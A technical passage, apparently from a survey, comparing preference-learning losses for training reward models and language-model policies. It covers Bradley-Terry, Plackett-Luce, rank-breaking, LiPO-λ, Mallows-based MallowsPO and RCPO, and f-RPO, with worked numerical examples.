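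The classifier estimates how often a response wins against the responses it was paired with. With random pairings, A wins 81% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 19%, so the logits are 1.42, 0 and −1.42, which puts the responses in the right order but makes the gaps about 40% too wide. Without random pairings, the order can be wrong. Suppose four responses have true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and annotators compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The second response wins 27% of the time and the third 73%, so a flexible classifier ranks the third above the second. The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this mistake because it uses only the difference within each pair. Unfortunately, Sun and colleagues' own analysis recommends this design, comparing responses that are close in score, for Bradley-Terry.

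Zhao and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023. Their classifier took one summary at a time and predicted "Good" or "Bad", and it agreed with 71.3% of held-out human preferences. A model of the same size that took both summaries together agreed with 73.2%. Judging the summaries separately was slightly less accurate, but the second model was not a Bradley-Terry model either, so we can't conclude from this comparison which loss gives better scores.

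### Where the size of the gap matters

Best-of-$n$ selection, where a developer samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, depends only on the order of the scores. The penalised objective also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because it compares policies by their average scores.

Changing the scores of responses can change which policy has the higher average score, even if the order of the responses stays the same. Suppose one policy always answers with B, and another answers with A half the time and C half the time. If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, both policies average 1. If they score 4, 1 and 0, the second policy averages 2 and the first averages 1. If they score 2, 1.5 and 0, the first averages 1.5 and the second averages 1.

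Averaging over prompts raises the same problem on a larger scale, because one network has to serve every prompt and an update that helps on one can hurt on another. Say 55% of people prefer the better response on the first prompt and 95% on the second. The gaps between the two responses' scores are then 0.2 and 2.9 with the logistic loss, 0.1 and 0.9 with the squared loss, and 1 and 1 with the hinge loss. Training on hinge scores would therefore give the two preferences equal weight, although one is nearly unanimous and the other is barely a majority. The IPO reward is the easiest to interpret, because its average over prompts is the share of comparisons that the policy would win against the responses in the dataset. An average of log-odds has no such interpretation, and a few near-unanimous prompts can dominate it.

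## Fitting whole rankings: the Plackett-Luce likelihood

Annotators often see more than two responses at once. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to train on such a ranking. Developers can extend the Bradley-Terry model to the whole ranking, or split the ranking into pairs and fit those. OpenAI split the rankings, which is simpler but treats overlapping comparisons as separate evidence.

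### Repeated choice from the top

The Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. If $y_1$ is the top response and $y_K$ the bottom one, the probability of the whole ranking is

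$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With two responses there is only one stage, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, the annotator picks A first with probability 0.665 and then B over C with probability 0.731, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.486.

The waiting-time derivation of the Bradley-Terry model also covers rankings if responses are ranked in the order their waits end. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once A's wait is over, B's chance of finishing before C is the same as if both had just started. An annotator can therefore produce Plackett-Luce rankings without making repeated choices, by perceiving the utility of each response once, with an independent Gumbel error, and sorting the responses by perceived utility.

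### The loss and its gradient

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is a sum with one term per stage:

$$L_{\mathrm{PL}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big[\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}-r(x,y_k)\Big]$$

Engineers who train search-ranking models call this loss ListMLE. For the ranking A, B, C, the loss is 0.41 from the first stage plus 0.31 from the second.

Each stage raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the scores of the other responses not yet ranked. The gradient of the stage's log-likelihood with respect to the chosen response's score is one minus that response's predicted probability. For each of the others, it is minus the predicted probability, so the gradients at each stage sum to zero.

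| Stage | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen from A, B and C | +0.335 | −0.245 | −0.090 |
| B chosen from B and C | none | +0.269 | −0.269 |
| Total | +0.335 | +0.024 | −0.359 |

For a response in the middle of a ranking, the terms that select better responses push its score down, and the term that selects the response itself pushes its score up. For B, these effects nearly cancel.

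The same loss can train a policy directly. In DPO's expression for the score, the prompt-only term $\beta\log Z(x)$ now multiplies the numerator and every part of the denominator by the same factor, $Z(x)^\beta$. It therefore cancels at the first stage and again at each later one, however many responses remain. This leaves

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO\text{-}PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\beta u_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\beta u_j}},\qquad u_k=\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x)}$$

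*Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (Blume, Uzkent et al., 2026) uses this loss to train models that describe videos, and credits it to the original DPO work. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) derives a similar loss, with no reference model, for sequences of actions. It also notes that each stage has the form of InfoNCE, a contrastive learning loss that trains a model to pick the right item out of a set.

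### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Rank-breaking replaces a ranking of $K$ responses with the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs it implies and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. A ranking of four gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives the loss for one prompt as the average over its pairs:

$$L_{\mathrm{RB}}=-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_j)-r(x,y_k)\big)$$

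OpenAI first shuffled the pairs from all the prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. With nine responses per prompt, each response appeared in eight separate updates, which is much like training on it eight times. OpenAI then kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch element. The reward model no longer overfitted, and its accuracy and log loss on held-out comparisons improved a lot. Training also took less computation, because the network could score each of the nine responses once instead of scoring two responses for each of the 36 pairs.

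The accuracy of the resulting reward models came close to the limit set by human disagreement. The annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In tests that each left out one group of annotators, the models predicted that group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on.

### Overlapping verdicts

Rank-breaking treats the pairs as independent judgements, although they come from one ranking. With the example scores, the two models give these probabilities:

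| Outcome | Plackett-Luce | Three independent Bradley-Terry pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| A cycle | 0 | 0.127 |

The independent model gives a probability of 0.127 to cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. But it gives each individual pair the correct probability. Adding up the probabilities of the Plackett-Luce rankings that place A above B gives 0.731, exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, and the same is true of the other two pairs. Rank-breaking therefore still finds the right scores when there is enough data, because the average gradient for every response's score is zero at the true scores.

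Rank-breaking overcounts the evidence in a ranking. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, but rank-breaking counts this as a third observation. Error bars that treat the pairs as independent are therefore too narrow. In the example, the true variance of the estimated gap between B and C is 38% larger than the variance computed under independence.

The full likelihood avoids the double counting and gives more precise estimates from the same rankings, but the improvement is small for short lists. To match its precision in the example, rank-breaking needs 9% more rankings for the gap between B and C, 5% more for A and C, and less than 1% more for A and B. If all the responses are equally good, rank-breaking needs 6% more rankings when each list has four responses and 14% more when each has nine, approaching a third more as the lists get longer.

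Under the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking of $K$ equally good responses is as informative as $2(K-H_K)$ independent comparisons spread evenly over the pairs, where $H_K=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$. A ranking of four is therefore equivalent to about 4 comparisons, although it contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine to about 12, although it contains 36. Ranking may still be more efficient for the annotator, who reads nine responses instead of the 24 in twelve separate pairs.

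Most of this value comes from the lower stages. Picking only the best of nine equally good responses is worth less than two pairwise comparisons. Saha and Gopalan (2018) prove a general version of this in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, for algorithms that choose which items to compare. If annotators report only the winner of each set, ranking the items takes essentially as many queries with larger sets as with pairs. If they rank the top $m$ items in each set, the number of queries falls by a factor of $m$. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) finds the same contrast when the task is to identify the single best item.

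The double counting also affects how much weight each prompt should get. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the averaging in OpenAI's loss as a way to stop prompts with many responses from dominating. Averaging gives a ranking of nine responses the same weight as a ranking of four, while a plain sum over pairs gives it six times the weight. When the responses are equally good, the most efficient ratio is three. Averaging therefore wastes some information in the longer rankings, although it may still be worthwhile as a guard against overfitting.

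### The efficiency theorem

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the full likelihood is the more efficient of the two fits. They assume that annotators' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the score is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. In a language model, using such a score corresponds to freezing the network and training only the last layer.

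Both estimates of the weights $\theta$ converge to the true value as the number of rankings $n$ grows. After multiplication by $\sqrt n$, the error of each approaches a normal distribution centred on zero. For the full likelihood, the covariance of that distribution is the inverse of the Fisher information, which is the smallest that standard estimators can reach. For rank-breaking it is

$$V=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[GG^\top\big]\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

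where $G$ is the gradient of the summed pair losses for one ranking and $\Sigma$ is the average curvature of that sum. If the pairs were independent, $\mathbb{E}[GG^\top]$ would equal $\Sigma$ and the formula would reduce to $\Sigma^{-1}$. The gradients of overlapping pairs are correlated, so the two matrices differ and $V$ is larger than the covariance for the full likelihood.

This theorem applies in the limit of many rankings. For a finite number, Zhu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error, which are lower for rank-breaking than for the full likelihood. The full likelihood's bound on squared error has an extra factor of $K^4$, which is 256 for rankings of four items and 6,561 for rankings of nine. They attribute this factor to a loose proof rather than a weakness of the method.

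Their simulation supports that reading. They drew the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted both losses. Both errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, by a wider margin with nine responses than with four. The simulated annotators followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, so the test checks the mathematics but cannot show whether the advantage holds for human rankings.

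An accurate estimate of $\theta$ also doesn't guarantee a good policy. The theorems measure the error mainly along directions in which the compared responses differ, and a policy may choose responses that the data barely cover. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses where always choosing the highest-scored one falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Scoring responses pessimistically when the data barely cover them solves the problem. The case uses pairs but carries over to rankings.

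### Longer rankings in practice

Before 2025, the theory had an embarrassing gap. A longer ranking contains more information, but the published error bounds stayed the same or got worse as $K$ grew. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, closed it for the case where an algorithm chooses which responses the annotator ranks. In each of $T$ rounds, their algorithm receives a prompt and builds a set of up to $K$ responses, adding them one at a time as long as the average uncertainty about the set does not fall. They bound how far the score of the finally chosen response falls short of the best. With $d$ features and sets of size $K$, the leading part of the bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

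$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}}$$

Doubling the length of the rankings therefore helps as much as doubling their number. This agrees with the count of equivalent comparisons above, which grows roughly in proportion to $K$. The leading term is the same for the full likelihood and rank-breaking, but a second term, which matters less as $T$ grows, is $K^4$ times as large for the full likelihood.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, rank-breaking did better than the full likelihood. On synthetic data with 5 features, 100 prompts and 100 candidate responses, both versions improved as the maximum set size rose from 2 to 10. With sets of up to five responses and 200 rounds, the shortfall was 0.04 for the full likelihood and 0.02 for rank-breaking. These experiments made a different comparison from that of Zhu and colleagues, whose findings they seem to contradict. Zhu and colleagues fitted both losses to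 rankings of sets chosen without using either loss, whereas in Lee and colleagues' experiments the loss also determined which responses the annotator ranked. To choose a set, the full-likelihood version needs an average over all possible rankings, which Lee and colleagues approximated with five random samples. They attribute rank-breaking's better results to the fact that it doesn't need this average.

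The difference in running time also comes from choosing the sets. With sets of up to ten, 200 rounds took 6.9 seconds with the full likelihood and 1.3 with rank-breaking. Updating the weights takes more computation with rank-breaking, because the algorithm makes one update per pair instead of one per stage. Developers who already have a fixed dataset of rankings do not choose sets, so neither advantage applies to them.

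Lee and colleagues also tested on two real collections of questions and answers, using a reward model in place of the annotator. Longer rankings helped there too, but the experiments used only the rank-breaking version. On the smaller collection, which has seven answers per question, their algorithm chose an average of only 4.8 answers, though it could have used all seven.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) compare the losses more directly in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. They had a vision-language model rank sets of three to five images of a simulated robot at work, then trained reward models on the rankings with each loss. They found no statistically significant difference after correcting for multiple tests, but with five runs per setting they could have detected only a large one.

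### Rankings produced in other ways

The efficiency theorem applies only if annotators' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. Rank-breaking recovers the right scores whenever each pair on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model, even if the full rankings don't follow Plackett-Luce.

Suppose annotators rank from the bottom up, discarding one response at a time with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$. Each pair still follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same score gaps, so rank-breaking recovers the scores 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. The full likelihood is based on choices from the top down, so it estimates the gap between B and C as 0.90 instead of 1, and more rankings do not correct the error.

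Near-duplicates cause a larger error. Suppose the list contains A, B, C and a paraphrase of A, and that A and its paraphrase always finish next to each other, with either equally likely to be first. Whenever A beats B, the paraphrase does too, and the full likelihood counts this as a second independent success, so the estimated gap between A and B is 1.3. Rank-breaking again gives 1, because the paraphrase does not change how often A beats B. This case is probably common, since responses sampled from one language model are often similar. The error comes from the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) shows that splitting choices from larger sets into pairs is also an efficient way to find the best item under many other distributions of annotators' errors, which do not have this independence property.

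Both fits are less accurate if annotators become careless further down the list. As an extreme case, suppose they choose the best of A, B and C according to the model and then order the other two by tossing a coin. The full likelihood gives a gap of 0.93 between A and B, which is nearly right, but only 0.21 between B and C. Rank-breaking gives 0.93 and 0.34. Using only the first choices would recover both gaps exactly. This kind of noise is a reason to keep lists short. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to small $K$ because people find it hard to compare many items. They cite a recommendation of no more than seven, though OpenAI's annotators sometimes ranked nine.

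Some rankings involve no judgement. Blume and colleagues start with a detailed caption for a video and have a language model add one error at a time, keeping the earlier ones, so each caption is worse than the one before. They prefer this to human rankings partly because people may have to order responses that are not really comparable, which adds noise. But an order that never varies gives no information about the size of the gaps, so, as with unanimous pairs, neither fit has finite true scores to estimate. The efficiency theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the full likelihood for such data.

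## Losses weighted by rank position and losses that use order alone

The Plackett-Luce loss penalizes mistakes at the bottom of a list at least as heavily as mistakes at the top. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 1.53 for a ranking that swaps A and B, and 1.72 for one that swaps B and C. A developer whose users see only one response would probably want mistakes at the top to count more. The Plackett-Luce likelihood also needs a particular noise model to turn rankings into score gaps. Search engine research offers a loss that gives more weight to the top of the list, and an older family of ranking models, which the statistician Colin Mallows introduced in 1957, uses the order of the responses instead of their scores.

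### Weighting pairs by their effect on the ranking

Search engineers often grade a ranked list by its *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG):

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{G_i}{D_i},\qquad G_i=2^{\psi_i}-1,\qquad D_i=\log_2(1+\tau_i)$$

Here $\psi_i$ is a grade between 0 and 1 for response $i$, and $\tau_i$ is its position in the model's ranking. A good response adds more to the total the nearer it is to the top. Suppose A, B, C and D have grades of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their gains are 0.87, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.07, and the four positions multiply the gains by 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. The correct order has a DCG of 1.32. Swapping A and D lowers it by 0.45, and swapping B and C lowers it by 0.01.

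Gradient descent can't maximise DCG directly, because DCG changes only when two responses trade places. LambdaLoss, a method from web search, keeps the logistic loss on pairs and multiplies each pair's loss by the amount DCG would change if the two responses swapped positions. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, apply it to language models, with the implicit reward as the score $s_i$. Their LiPO-λ loss for one prompt is

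$$L=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j} w_{ij}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big),\qquad w_{ij}=|G_i-G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{D_i}-\frac{1}{D_j}\right|$$

If every weight were 1, this would be the DPO loss summed over all the pairs in the list, which is rank-breaking. LiPO-λ is therefore DPO over all pairs with unequal weights. For the four graded responses, the weights are:

| Pair | Difference in gain | Weight if the model ranks A, B, C, D | Weight if the model ranks B, C, D, A |
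|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.45 | 0.167 | 0.257 |
| A and C | 0.55 | 0.273 | 0.109 |
| A and D | 0.79 | 0.452 | 0.055 |
| B and C | 0.09 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| B and D | 0.34 | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| C and D | 0.25 | 0.017 | 0.032 |

When the model has the order right, the pair A and D counts 26 times as much as the pair C and D.

The weights change during training because DCG depends on the model's current ranking. In the last column, the model wrongly ranks A last. Swapping A with B, which it ranks first, would now raise DCG the most, so that pair has the largest weight. The weight on A and D falls to 0.055 even though the model has them the wrong way round, because they are third and fourth and swapping them would barely raise DCG. Liu and colleagues cite search research in which weights based on the model's own ranking worked better than weights based on the correct ranking. At the start of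 training, the policy equals the reference model and every implicit reward is zero, so the first weights depend on how the software breaks ties.

### Where the grades come from

LiPO-λ needs grades because a ranking alone gives no differences in gain. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt and had an 11-billion-parameter preference model estimate the probability that each response beats each of the others. A response's grade is its average probability of winning. They compare a list with grades of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 to one with grades of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Plackett-Luce treats the two lists identically, but LiPO-λ gives the pair of top and bottom responses 50 times as much weight in the first list.

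When they had only human rankings, Liu and colleagues counted a higher rank as a certain win and a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. Three ranked responses then always get grades of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. The loss still gives more weight to the top of the list, but it no longer reflects how much the responses differ in quality.

The grades also affect only the weight of a pair. The loss treats the response with the higher grade as the winner, so a pair that the preference model puts at 55% to 45% counts as a definite win with a small weight. The weight controls only how fast the gap between the two responses' scores widens. No term limits the gap, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows towards infinity, as it does for unanimous labels.

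When many annotators rank the same list, the fitted score gaps become finite again but are still inaccurate, because votes for and against a response can carry different average weights. Suppose annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model, responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the grades come from the annotators' ranks. Fitting each pair separately then gives gaps of 1.10 for A over B, 1.04 for B over C and 2.22 for A over C, instead of 1, 1 and 2. LiPO-λ thus prioritizes the top positions and large differences in grade, but its score gaps no longer match preference shares. In Liu and colleagues' comparisons, it did better than equally weighted pairs and the Plackett-Luce loss.

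### The Mallows model

A Mallows model assigns a probability to each complete ranking $\mu$ according to its distance from a central ranking $\mu_0$:

$$P(\mu)=\frac{\phi^{\,d(\mu,\mu_0)}}{Z},\qquad 0<\phi\le 1$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The *dispersion parameter* $\phi$ is the factor by which each extra unit of distance multiplies the probability. If $\phi$ is 1, all rankings are equally likely, and as $\phi$ approaches 0, the probability of the central ranking approaches 1. The distance can be Kendall's, which is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, or Spearman's, which is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Reversing a list of three gives a Kendall distance of 3 and a Spearman distance of 8.

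Annotators rarely rank every possible response, and most versions become intractable when they don't. The probability that someone picks A from a subset is the total probability of all the complete rankings that put A above the rest of the subset. Ten possible responses have 3.6 million rankings, and a language model can write far more than ten responses. For most distances, no simple formula gives this total. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) computes such probabilities by inserting one item at a time into a partial ranking. But the calculation needs the central rank of every item, including those the annotator never saw, and nobody knows these ranks for a language model's responses.

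Pairs are easier. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, use a known formula for Kendall's distance. If two responses are $m$ places apart in the central ranking, the probability that an annotator orders them correctly is

$$\frac{m+1}{1-\phi^{m+1}}-\frac{m}{1-\phi^{m}}$$

At $\phi=0.5$ this is 67% for neighbours, 76% for responses two places apart and 84% for responses three places apart. To avoid estimating the central ranking, Chen and colleagues treat the negative of a response's rank as its score in the penalised objective. They then replace $m$ with the gap in implicit rewards and train the policy on the resulting likelihood.

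The version with Spearman's distance uses the pair probability $\sigma(-2\log\phi(x)\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in implicit rewards. This is DPO with a different scale for each prompt, and it reduces to ordinary DPO at $\phi=0.61$. Strictly, the formula applies to a pair compared on its own. Among complete rankings of three responses with that $\phi$, 76% put the first above the second, while the formula gives 73%.

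The scale relaxes the Bradley-Terry assumption that annotators' biases have the same spread for every prompt. Where people agree, $-2\log\phi$ is large, so training initially widens the gap faster. But a smaller gap is then enough to fit the data. An 80% majority gives a gap of 1.39 at a scale of 1 and 0.69 at a scale of 2. Chen and colleagues report better results than DPO but leave open why the method helps. MallowsPO preserves differences in agreement between prompts, provided that someone can estimate them, and still uses the size of the gaps.

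### A distance with a simple formula

Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, found a distance that makes choices from subsets easy to compute, the *reverse major index* (RMJ). To calculate it for a ranking of $n$ responses, go down the list and look at each neighbouring pair. Whenever the response at position $i$ is directly above one that the central ranking puts higher, add $n-i$. With A, B, C as the central ranking and $\phi=0.5$, the two distances give:

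| Ranking | Kendall distance | Probability | RMJ distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.381 | 0 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.190 | 1 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.190 | 2 | 0.095 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.095 | 1 | 0.190 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.095 | 2 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.048 | 3 | 0.048 |

With RMJ, the probability of choosing response $y$ from a subset $S$ is

$$P(y\mid S)=\frac{\phi^{\,d(y,S)}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{|S|-1}}$$

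where $d(y,S)$ is the number of responses in $S$ that the central ranking puts above $y$. Responses outside the subset don't matter, and each step down the ranking multiplies the probability by $\phi$. At $\phi=0.5$, annotators choose A from the three responses 57% of the time, B 29% and C 14%.

For a pair, the formula gives an error rate of $\phi/(1+\phi)$ however far apart the two responses are, so it assumes that annotators make mistakes as often on obvious comparisons as on close ones. If annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for responses A, B and C, the best Mallows-RMJ fit would predict 78% correct choices for all three pairs, when the true rates would be 73% for neighbours and 88% for A and C. But because the model uses only the order of the responses, a wrong assumption about how quality translates into agreement can't distort the scores.

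The simple formula also has odder consequences. It makes B, C, A twice as likely as B, A, C, which implies that an annotator who mistakenly puts B first will usually put C above A. Adding or removing a response also changes the odds between the others. A leads C by 4 to 1 when B is included and by 2 to 1 when it isn't. This departure from the independence of irrelevant alternatives does not solve the problem of near-duplicates. If a paraphrase of A takes second place in the central ranking, B's share falls from 29% to 13%, a larger drop than in the Plackett-Luce example.

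### From choice model to training loss

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) gives a general recipe called ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO). A developer picks a choice model, writes the probability of each annotator's choice as a function of the scores, replaces the scores with implicit rewards and minimises the negative log-probability. The Bradley-Terry model leads to DPO, and the Plackett-Luce model to the loss for whole rankings, which is cut off after the first $k$ choices if annotators ranked only the best $k$.

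For Mallows-RMJ, Tang and Feng use the same step as Chen and colleagues and treat the negative of the central rank as the score. The number of responses that rank above the annotator's choice $y_w$ then equals the number with a higher implicit reward. Taking the negative logarithm of the choice probability gives

$$L_{\text{best}}=-\log\phi(x)\sum_{y_i\in S\setminus\{y_w\}}\mathbb{1}[s_i>s_w]$$

plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With only two responses, this is the 0-1 loss multiplied by a weight for the prompt. Maximum likelihood under Mallows-RMJ therefore means minimising a weighted count of ordering errors.

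If the annotator ranks the best $k$ responses as $y_1,\dots,y_k$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{top-}k}=-\log\phi(x)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}(|S|-i)\,\mathbb{1}[s_{i+1}>s_i]+\sum_{y_j\notin\{y_1,\dots,y_k\}}\mathbb{1}[s_j>s_k]\Big)$$

When annotators rank only the best two of five responses, the loss adds 4 if the second response scores above the first, and 1 for each unranked response that scores above the second. It does not compare the unranked responses with one another, so annotators don't have to order responses they can barely tell apart. It also does not compare the first response with the unranked ones, but if the first scores above the second and the second scores above the unranked ones, the first must score above them too.

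Like the 0-1 loss, these losses have no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace each step $\mathbb{1}[s_i>s_w]$ with the logistic sigmoid $\sigma(s_i-s_w)$. Each comparison then pushes $s_w$ up and $s_i$ down with a gradient of magnitude $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ times the prompt's weight, where $\Delta=s_i-s_w$. This magnitude is greatest when the scores are equal and shrinks as the gap between them grows, whichever score is higher.

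This makes the method behave quite differently from Plackett-Luce when the model strongly disagrees with an annotator. Suppose an annotator picks the best of five responses, and the model scores the chosen response and three of its rivals at 0 and the fourth rival at 5. The Plackett-Luce loss pushes the high-scoring rival down with a gradient of 0.97 and each of the others with 0.007. For the smoothed Mallows-RMJ loss, before the prompt's weight is applied, the gradients are 0.007 for the high-scoring rival and 0.25 for each of the others. Mallows-RMJ therefore limits the damage if the annotator made a mistake, but leaves the mistake largely uncorrected if the model made it.

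### Estimating dispersion from entropy

The loss also needs $\phi(x)$ for each prompt, and most datasets have too few judgements per prompt to estimate it. Chen and colleagues proposed a substitute that uses no preference labels. If a language model is nearly certain of each next token, they assume that people agree about the answer too, and if its predictions are spread out, that people disagree. The measure of spread is entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Tang and Feng extend the estimate from two responses to a whole list. For responses of similar length, it is roughly

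$$-\log\phi(x)\approx-\log\frac{\bar H}{\log V}$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the next-token predictions along the responses and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens, an average entropy of 1 (in natural-log units) gives the prompt a weight of 2.5, and an entropy of 0.5 gives it 3.2. Taken literally, these values mean that annotators misjudge 8% and 4% of pairs. Chen and colleagues treat the estimate as relative only and rescale it to average 1 over the dataset.

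The estimate looks sensible on some examples from a dialogue dataset, where it separates "What is the capital of Kentucky?", on which people should agree, from "How do you get over a fear?", on which they may not. It also tracked the true dispersion when Chen and colleagues tested it on rankings drawn from a Mallows model with a known dispersion. But they computed the entropy in that test from the winning and losing items themselves, so it doesn't show that a language model's uncertainty about its next word reflects human disagreement about quality. A model can be uncertain about its next word because a factual answer has many equally good wordings, and it can be very sure of its wording on a question that divides people.

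### How much of the likelihood survives

Tang and Feng present RCPO as maximum-likelihood estimation. This is accurate for the Plackett-Luce version but fits Mallows-RMJ poorly, even before any approximation. The derivation starts from a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(-\text{rank}/\beta)$, in which neighbouring ranks are exactly one unit of score apart. The exact Mallows-RMJ loss depends only on the order of the implicit rewards, so it can't distinguish that policy from others that give the same order.

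The sigmoid makes the loss depend on the size of the gaps again, but the best gap doesn't reflect how strong the preference is. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer one response to another, the average smoothed loss for the pair is proportional to $p-(2p-1)\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap. For any majority, this loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the best gap is infinite whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer the response. Tang and Feng see an advantage in rewarding wider gaps, which they compare to adding a margin.

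The smoothed loss is also no longer the negative logarithm of a probability. For a pair, the exact model gives the two possible orders weights of 1 and $\phi$, which always sum to $1+\phi$. After smoothing, the sum of the weights depends on the gap, and the loss omits the term that would correct for this. Including that term would cancel about a sixth of the reduction in loss from widening the gap from zero to infinity at $\phi=0.5$, and nearly half at $\phi=0.1$.

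For a single prompt, the entropy estimate only multiplies the whole loss, so it doesn't change which order is best. Across prompts, it determines which preferences the network learns when it can't satisfy all of them, and it depends on the language model's confidence instead of the annotators' votes. The practical method is more accurately described as a smooth count of ordering errors, with larger weights for prompts where the model's predictions are confident. The likelihood argument doesn't establish that this count is a good training loss, but it could still be one, and the Mallows-RMJ version with the best two responses did well in most of Tang and Feng's tests.

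### Ranked f-divergences

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, October 2026) introduces f-RPO, which divides ranked responses into two overlapping pools and trains the policy to tell the pools apart. The method is named after f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that includes the KL divergence.

To fill the pools from a list of $k$ responses, they choose a rank $i$ with probability proportional to $k-i$ and put that response in the preferred pool. They then choose a lower rank $j$ with probability proportional to $j-i$ and put that response in the other pool. For a list of four:

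| Response | Share of preferred pool, $a_i$ | Share of other pool, $b_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| A (first) | 50% | 0% |
| B | 33% | 8% |
| C | 17% | 28% |
| D (last) | 0% | 64% |

Each f-divergence gives a different loss. The two that worked best in their experiments were reverse KL and total variation:

$$L_{\mathrm{RKL}}=\sum_i\big(a_i\,e^{-s_i}+b_i\,s_i\big),\qquad L_{\mathrm{TV}}=\tfrac12\sum_i(b_i-a_i)\,\sigma(s_i)$$

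Both losses use each response's score on its own rather than the differences between scores. With two responses and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, f-RPO becomes the plain classifier loss of Sun and colleagues, with implicit rewards as the scores.

Haldar and colleagues prove that at the optimum a better response never has a lower implicit reward than a worse one. The theorem assumes that every ranking sorts the responses by true utility without error, that the responses are independent draws from one distribution, and that the policy can reach the ideal scores exactly. Since the losses don't use gaps between scores, the prompt-only term in DPO's formula for the score no longer cancels. Because a policy's probabilities have to sum to one, there may then be no policy with the ideal scores.

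The order in the theorem also allows ties. With total variation, the best score is plus infinity for any response that is more common in the preferred pool and minus infinity for any that is more common in the other pool, so A and B tie at the top and C and D tie at the bottom. At the exact optimum, this version keeps the division between better and worse responses but loses the order within each group. Training stops well before that point, so a real policy can still show a finer order.

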